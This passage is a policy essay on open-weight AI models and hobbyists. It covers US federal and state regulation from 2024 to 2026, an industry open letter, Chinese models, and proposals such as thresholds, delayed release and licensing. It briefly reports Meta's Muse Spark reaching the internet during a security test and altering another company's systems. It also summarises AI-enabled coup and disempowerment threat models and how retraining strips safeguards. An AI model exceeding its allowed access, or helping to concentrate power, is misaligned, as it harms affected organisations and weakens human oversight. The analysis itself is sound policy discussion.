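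California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. A law based on that reasoning could have affected hobbyists more than SB 1047 would have. The bill's opponents got the veto they wanted, but Newsom did not mention open models in the message, and it gives no evidence that he acted to protect open weights.

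A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It keeps the 10^26-operation threshold but has no shutdown requirement.

### Open weights in federal policy, 2024–2025

The federal government considered the same question more openly. In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which led the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study models whose weights were widely available. The agency invited public comments and received 332.

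In July 2024, the NTIA reported that it had found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

Academics probably influenced this conclusion. Early in 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their colleagues argued that regulators should consider the "marginal risk" of open models, meaning the additional harm people could do with them compared with closed models or ordinary tools such as search engines. The NTIA cited their work and built its assessment around the same idea. This is better evidence of influence than a count of comments, but it does not prove that academics were decisive, because large companies wanted the same result.

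In January 2025, during Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department published an export rule that controlled model weights for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted any model whose developer had published the weights. It also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one. The department reasoned that the benefits of open weights currently outweighed their risks. The NTIA, another part of the department, had reached a very similar conclusion six months earlier.

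In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Commerce said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. Open-model advocates cannot claim much credit for the decision. The rule mostly concerned the sale of AI chips and had never restricted the weights that hobbyists downloaded. Nvidia, which sells the chips, had publicly attacked it.

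By then the main argument for open weights had changed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful open-weight model, and American advocates could now argue that restrictions would leave the world using Chinese models. The administration adopted this argument in its Action Plan that July. It left developers to decide whether to release weights, called for leading American open models "founded on American values", and promised to help start-ups and academics get computing power.

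The administration received more than 10,000 comments before it wrote the plan, including some from companies and investors that favoured open weights. Officials also had their own strategic reasons for supporting open weights. David Sacks, who co-signed the plan's introduction, was a technology investor before he joined the White House. Hobbyists benefited mainly because the government officially encouraged the companies that supplied them.

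### The open letter of July 2026

The argument about China became less useful to hobbyists in the summer of 2026, when officials considered banning Chinese models. The administration reportedly revived the idea around 20 July. Four days later, 25 companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The companies did not mention China, and none of them then sold access to a closed frontier model.

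Microsoft organised the letter and published it as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories admitted that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find flaws more easily in open models. They also asked the government to fund computing power and datasets, and not to ban distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. American officials had accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy frontier models.

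By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models but have also released open ones. The signatories had good commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for them, and many of the start-ups build products on them. DoorDash signed around the time two House committees were questioning it about its use of Chinese models.

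Hobbyists would recognise some of the signatories. EleutherAI began as a volunteer group, Ollama and LM Studio make popular software for running models at home, and Prime Intellect and Nous Research train models over the internet. But every signatory was an organisation, and most were companies. People who ran models at home could not sign as individuals.

Individuals did sign a different letter that week. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 1,324 employees of frontier companies asked the government to support tools for slowing AI development. Their names carried weight because of where they worked.

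Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that powerful open models are hard to control because nobody can revoke or update them, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In reply to the letter, Amodei called for action against large-scale distillation but said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

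Trump's order of 2 June had not mentioned open models, but the framework that officials presented on 4 August exempted them. Mitchell reports in *SCOOP* (2026) that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. The timing fits the idea that the companies won the exemption, but officials might have exempted open models without any letter. Sacks already supported open weights in public, and the government had encouraged them for a year. The framework was also meant for the most capable models, and the best open ones were some months behind.

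The exemption is also easy to remove. Mitchell's sources said officials told companies at the same meetings that they were considering extending the framework to open models. No law prevents this, and since the framework is secret, hobbyists might not learn of a change until a developer delayed a release.

### Chinese models and the House investigation

A ban on Chinese models would affect hobbyists more than any measure the United States has taken, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics warned that a person who downloaded a Chinese model might face up to 20 years in prison. Congress has not passed the bill.

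In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began a narrower investigation. They were concerned about the growing use of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They first wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in July to DoorDash (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). In the DoorDash letter they acknowledged that these models could be cheaper and easier to customise, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

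By the end of July, Airbnb and Anysphere had discussed their use of Chinese models with the committees, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The chairmen were examining the risks of American companies building such models into their business, and all their known letters went to companies. Hobbyists were not the target of the investigation and had no visible role in it.

### The bills before Congress

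Several bills were pending in late 2026 and would lapse if they did not pass before that Congress ended in early January 2027. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Neither bill would need to regulate people who run models at home to achieve its purpose, though an audit requirement could discourage a developer from publishing weights.

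Conner also mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at a system of control. He wants the President to have a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Any duty to shut down models would raise the problem Wiener faced in 2024, because a developer cannot switch off a file on someone else's computer. Congress could exempt downloaded copies, as Wiener did, or ban developers from publishing the weights of the most powerful models.

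The courts might limit the second option. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open weights. A single hobbyist with a good lawyer could use that protection without a lobbying organisation, as long as weights were still available to download.

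Campaign money has come almost entirely from the industry. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation of AI, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The group also campaigns on other AI issues, so not all of this money is for open weights. No hobbyist organisation has comparable funds.

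### How much can hobbyists take credit for?

Hobbyists and companies wanted the same thing in nearly all of these disputes, so it is hard to tell how much influence each had. A case where their interests differed would be a better test. This happened in wireless in 1917, when the League obtained an exemption from the Padgett bill that helped the amateurs but not the companies.

The closest equivalent is the $10 million threshold in SB 1047. It would have protected people who spent less than that modifying a model, while Meta and other large developers would have remained responsible for what those people did. Large developers therefore had no reason to ask for it in that form. Small start-ups did, and they had the support of Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, so hobbyists cannot claim sole credit for it. The threshold never took effect, and it would not have helped hobbyists much if Meta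 had responded by keeping its weights private.

The NTIA's consultation is the other plausible case, because individuals could take part on the same terms as companies, but university researchers had the clearest influence on it. The two later decisions that mattered most to hobbyists were the Action Plan's support for open weights and the exemption from the 2026 framework. Both followed lobbying by some of the world's richest companies.

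A ban on Chinese models could divide American developers and hobbyists, because it would remove the developers' cheapest competitors but also take away most of the hobbyists' best models. Google and OpenAI signed a letter against restricting open weights in July 2026, but it did not mention China, so signing it did not commit them to defending Chinese models.

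## Should hobbyists be able to block state control of AI?

Few people would object to hobbyists lobbying against a law that gave the state control of AI. It is harder to say whether they should be able to defeat such a law after it has passed, by keeping and sharing powerful models anyway. That depends on whether a state that held frontier AI alone would be more dangerous than a public that shared it, and on who has the right to decide.

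### If only the state had frontier AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research institute Forethought, sets out the main argument for resistance. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. AI systems that outperformed human experts could replace these people, and their makers could build them to obey one leader. If a small group also had exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design and planning, it might become too strong for anyone else to stop. Merging all frontier development into one government project would make exclusive access more likely, so the paper advises governments to avoid centralising AI unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

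Forethought made this argument in April 2025, and it assumes AI far more capable than existed then. AI has since moved closer to that level in hacking, at least. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute had observed, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

A government could also escape public control without a coup. It normally has to keep its police and army satisfied, because they could refuse orders or overthrow it. The threat of unrest makes it listen to everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how automated surveillance and weapons could weaken these restraints.

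These are good reasons for several independent parties to hold powerful AI, but hobbyists need not be among them. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with "multiple independent stakeholders" and expects developers to keep advanced hacking and military research from the public for safety reasons. It also warns that once AI speeds up its own development, a few months' delay could become an enormous gap. Hobbyists with one good graphics card were already up to a year behind the frontier in 2025, so they would be a weak check on a government that had the best models.

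A company could abuse exclusive access too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted use of the company's newest system and gradually uses it to gain power. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are among the people most likely to attempt a coup, along with heads of state and military officials. It wants governments to supervise those projects more closely. If hobbyists could block every kind of state control, they would prevent that supervision.

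*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) offers a way to judge whether dividing power would help. A country might have several routes to recovery from a seizure of power, each of which needs the cooperation of certain people or companies. A coalition can block every route if it includes at least one indispensable member of each. Mathematicians call such a group a hitting set. If the legislature, the courts and the newspapers all rented AI from one cloud provider, that provider could cut off all three. People can run models on private computers without the provider's permission, which adds a route that is weak but hard to block.

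Open-weight models already have a more modest use, which is to help dissidents work in private. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues that dissidents need AI that no company or government can watch. Companies can read what people ask their closed models, and governments can demand the records. The foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, and Gladstein has seen activists use AI to build tools for organising protests securely. He admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for this work. The police can also download the same models as the protesters and run them on far more computers.

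### Do outsiders find faults that developers miss?

Microsoft and many other companies made the usual case for outside scrutiny in the industry letter they signed in July 2026. They argued that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while anyone with the weights can examine a model for weaknesses and try to fix them. They added that if a country relies on a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure.

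Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 is some evidence for this. During a security test, it reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. The public learned of this when Meta disclosed it on 5 August, nearly four weeks after the model went on sale, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Outsiders with the weights would not have known about an incident in a private test, but they could have run their own tests.

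Some safety research does require weights, including some of AISI's. But AISI is a government body with professional staff, and the letter gives no example of a hobbyist finding a fault that a developer had missed. Finding a fault is also easier than repairing it, and repairs are harder with open models than with closed ones because developers cannot correct the copies people have downloaded.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected the letter's assumption in a company statement that month. He thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has money at stake, as the letter's signatories do.

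### Skilled amateurs in an emergency

The wireless amateurs' best claim on the government was that the Navy had needed them in 1917. AI hobbyists could similarly claim that they are needed to help defend against cyberattacks. The industry letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. People who had practised on such models at home might be able to help a hospital or a town council that has no security staff.

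Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If he is right, giving both sides the same models would help attackers more, at least for now, which is a reason for caution.

The history also supports letting people experiment with AI in normal times, but it does not support a right to resist state control in an emergency. The Navy recruited amateurs in the same month that it closed their stations. It benefited from skills they had learned before the war, when the law let them practise, and it did not need them to keep transmitting.

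### How attackers use open models

By late 2026 there was firmer evidence of harm. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Attackers were using frameworks that direct an AI model through the steps of an attack. Security testers had originally built these frameworks to check their clients' defences. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because the frameworks were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to models over the internet. One framework was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

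The NCSC also said that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker could not already get. It found their activity easy to detect, though it said future tools might be stealthier. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Because it mentioned open models and illegal resellers together, we can't tell from its finding how many attacks would have failed if nobody had released weights. The NCSC had earlier forecast that capable open models would help both attackers and defenders build tools.

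Criminals use closed models as well. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Closed developers have the advantage of being able to ban users, while nobody can cut off a person who runs a downloaded model. But the resellers show that determined users can get around bans.

Some people conclude that restrictions would come too late. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an earlier Chinese open model. It found the model competitive with leading closed models on structured security tasks, but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. Attackers who already have a useful model lose less if the next one stays closed. They might still gain a lot from a much better model, and AISI says its tests cannot predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps of April 2026.

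Wide access to AI could do more harm in biology than in hacking. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. If he is right, wide access would not help defenders as much as attackers. He says testing models before release should settle whether the worry is justified.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives the example of Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model for help starting a pandemic after someone had removed its safeguards. The model answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was accurate or went beyond what a search engine would find, so the example shows that the safeguards were gone but does not show that the model was dangerous.

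A proven danger of this kind would justify testing every powerful model for it, including the government's own, and keeping any that failed away from the public. It still would not justify state ownership of all frontier AI.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Both sides agree that a developer cannot withdraw weights after publishing them. Much of the debate therefore depends on whether safeguards still work after other people modify the model.

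Most current safeguards do not survive retraining well. *TamperBench* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that developers often test only the original model. A small amount of harmful retraining can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and even retraining for an innocent purpose can weaken its safeguards. A hobbyist who retrains a model to write better stories might make it less safe without meaning to. AISI found that the safeguards on recent open models barely hindered its hacking tests.

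*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a more promising method, which is to remove material about biological threats from the training text so that the model never learns it. The filtered models resisted retraining better than the alternatives in every case but one, and withstood more of it than earlier studies had tried. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge. Filtering may work less well for hacking, because a model needs many of the same skills to attack software as to write and repair it.

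Critics of a ban say it would stop only law-abiding users, since copies of a model's weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a few websites or run models on rented servers, and that American law can reach both. This reply is fairly convincing for the largest models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which most people would have to rent computers to run. It is much less convincing for models that fit on one graphics card, which a user can copy to a memory stick and run at home. A ban would therefore control the strongest open models more effectively than the ones hobbyists run themselves.

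### Would a hobbyists' veto be democratic?

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, doubt that open weights deliver as much democracy or accountability as their supporters claim. Few people have the skills and expensive equipment needed to run and modify a large model. Voters did not choose these people and cannot remove them. If an elected legislature restricted a dangerous model after a public debate, hobbyists who made the law useless would be overruling everybody else.

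The decision to publish weights is even less democratic, because one company makes it and no later vote can reverse it. Many of those companies are Chinese, and their government may not always allow them to publish. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. American hobbyists who relied on Chinese models to escape US government control would therefore depend on Chinese government policy.

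State control can be undemocratic too. In 2026, the American framework for reviewing AI models was secret, and Congress had not voted on it. Hobbyists would have a much stronger obligation to obey a law with published standards and a right to appeal to the courts.

If favouring state control proved to be a mistake, voters might be unable to reverse it, just as they cannot recall a published model. Forethought fears that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company with a temporary lead in AI could make its dominance permanent, for instance by shaping regulation in its own favour.

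The best protection against this is to give legislatures, courts and competing developers enough access to AI to check the government. They are stronger than hobbyists and easier to hold to account. Hobbyists' private copies could be a last resort if those institutions failed. That possibility is a good reason to let people keep and study models that are not especially dangerous, but it does not justify giving them the power to defeat any law they dislike.

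### Exemptions below a threshold

In August 2026 Amodei called the choice between concentrated power and wide distribution of AI a false one (Fortune, 2026). The month before, Amodei had proposed compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and a complete exemption for less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Under this proposal, hobbyists could keep using and modifying any model below the threshold.

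The choice of threshold would determine whether a model like GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was exempt. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. GLM-5.2 would have been exempt if the threshold moved with the frontier and exempted every model at least five months behind, but not if the threshold were fixed at GPT-5.2's level. As the frontier advanced, a fixed threshold would leave hobbyists further behind, while a moving one would eventually exempt models that were dangerous even though they trailed the frontier.

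An exemption for small developers would not have covered GLM-5.2, because its developer, Z.ai, was worth about $65 billion that July. Hobbyists get their best models from large companies, so the exemption would protect what they build themselves but not what they download. A threshold based on training compute would become outdated, because better methods keep producing stronger models with less computation.

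Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, objects that Anthropic's rules would ban everything that makes open models good. The objection has some force, because if testers assumed that somebody would remove a model's safeguards, a developer could publish the weights only if the model was harmless without those safeguards. Amodei had also argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

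### Delayed release

A developer could also sell supervised access to a model first and publish the weights later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a related system of tiers, in which a developer may release a model more openly as the developer shows that it is safe. AISI treats the existing gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, though it does not call for a compulsory delay. Under a delay, hobbyists would still get the same models, but later.

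Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by the 27th, which gave governments up to eleven days to test the model first. The British and American institutes did so, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable at hacking than the most recent leading models. That was enough time for a preliminary check, but Moonshot had chosen the date itself, and neither government could have ordered a Chinese company to wait if the results had been alarming.

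A delay helps only if defenders use it to prepare. Most of the attacks the NCSC described in November exploited weaknesses that organisations could have fixed long before. A delay of a few months would achieve little against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for.

### Licensed access

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that without much better safety standards, each new open-weight model is an "uncontrolled experiment on the public". Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, suggests that in future only verified users might get the weights of some advanced models, and only for approved purposes in high-stakes fields. It compares this to restricted access to medical databases.

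Licensing need not exclude hobbyists. The Radio Act of 1912 let amateurs transmit if they qualified for a licence, and a government could likewise create an AI licence for people with no university or employer behind them. But a radio inspector could shut down an amateur who broke the rules, while no one could recall a model that a licensed user had leaked. Regulators would probably respond to that risk by approving few people or by making licensees work on supervised servers.

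The Human Rights Foundation could probably get a licence, but the activists it trains would have particular difficulty. Those living under authoritarian governments would have to put their names on a list of approved users, which could be dangerous if the list leaked, and organising a protest might not be an approved purpose. The scheme would do them little harm if it covered only models with exceptional biological or hacking abilities, but a great deal if it covered every good personal assistant.

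### Public compute

The letter Microsoft and the other companies signed in July also asked policymakers to help start-ups and researchers get computing power. This would address hobbyists' dependence on companies more directly than the other proposals, because it would help people outside the largest companies train new models.

Marin is an example of what such a programme could pay for. Its small staff used donated chips to do far more computation than any decentralised network had managed. A public grant as large as that donation could support a similar laboratory without a wealthy donor. Hobbyists could download the laboratory's models, although frontier companies would still have far more compute. But the government could refuse to renew the grant or forbid the laboratory to publish its weights, so hobbyists could not count on public compute in a dispute with the state.
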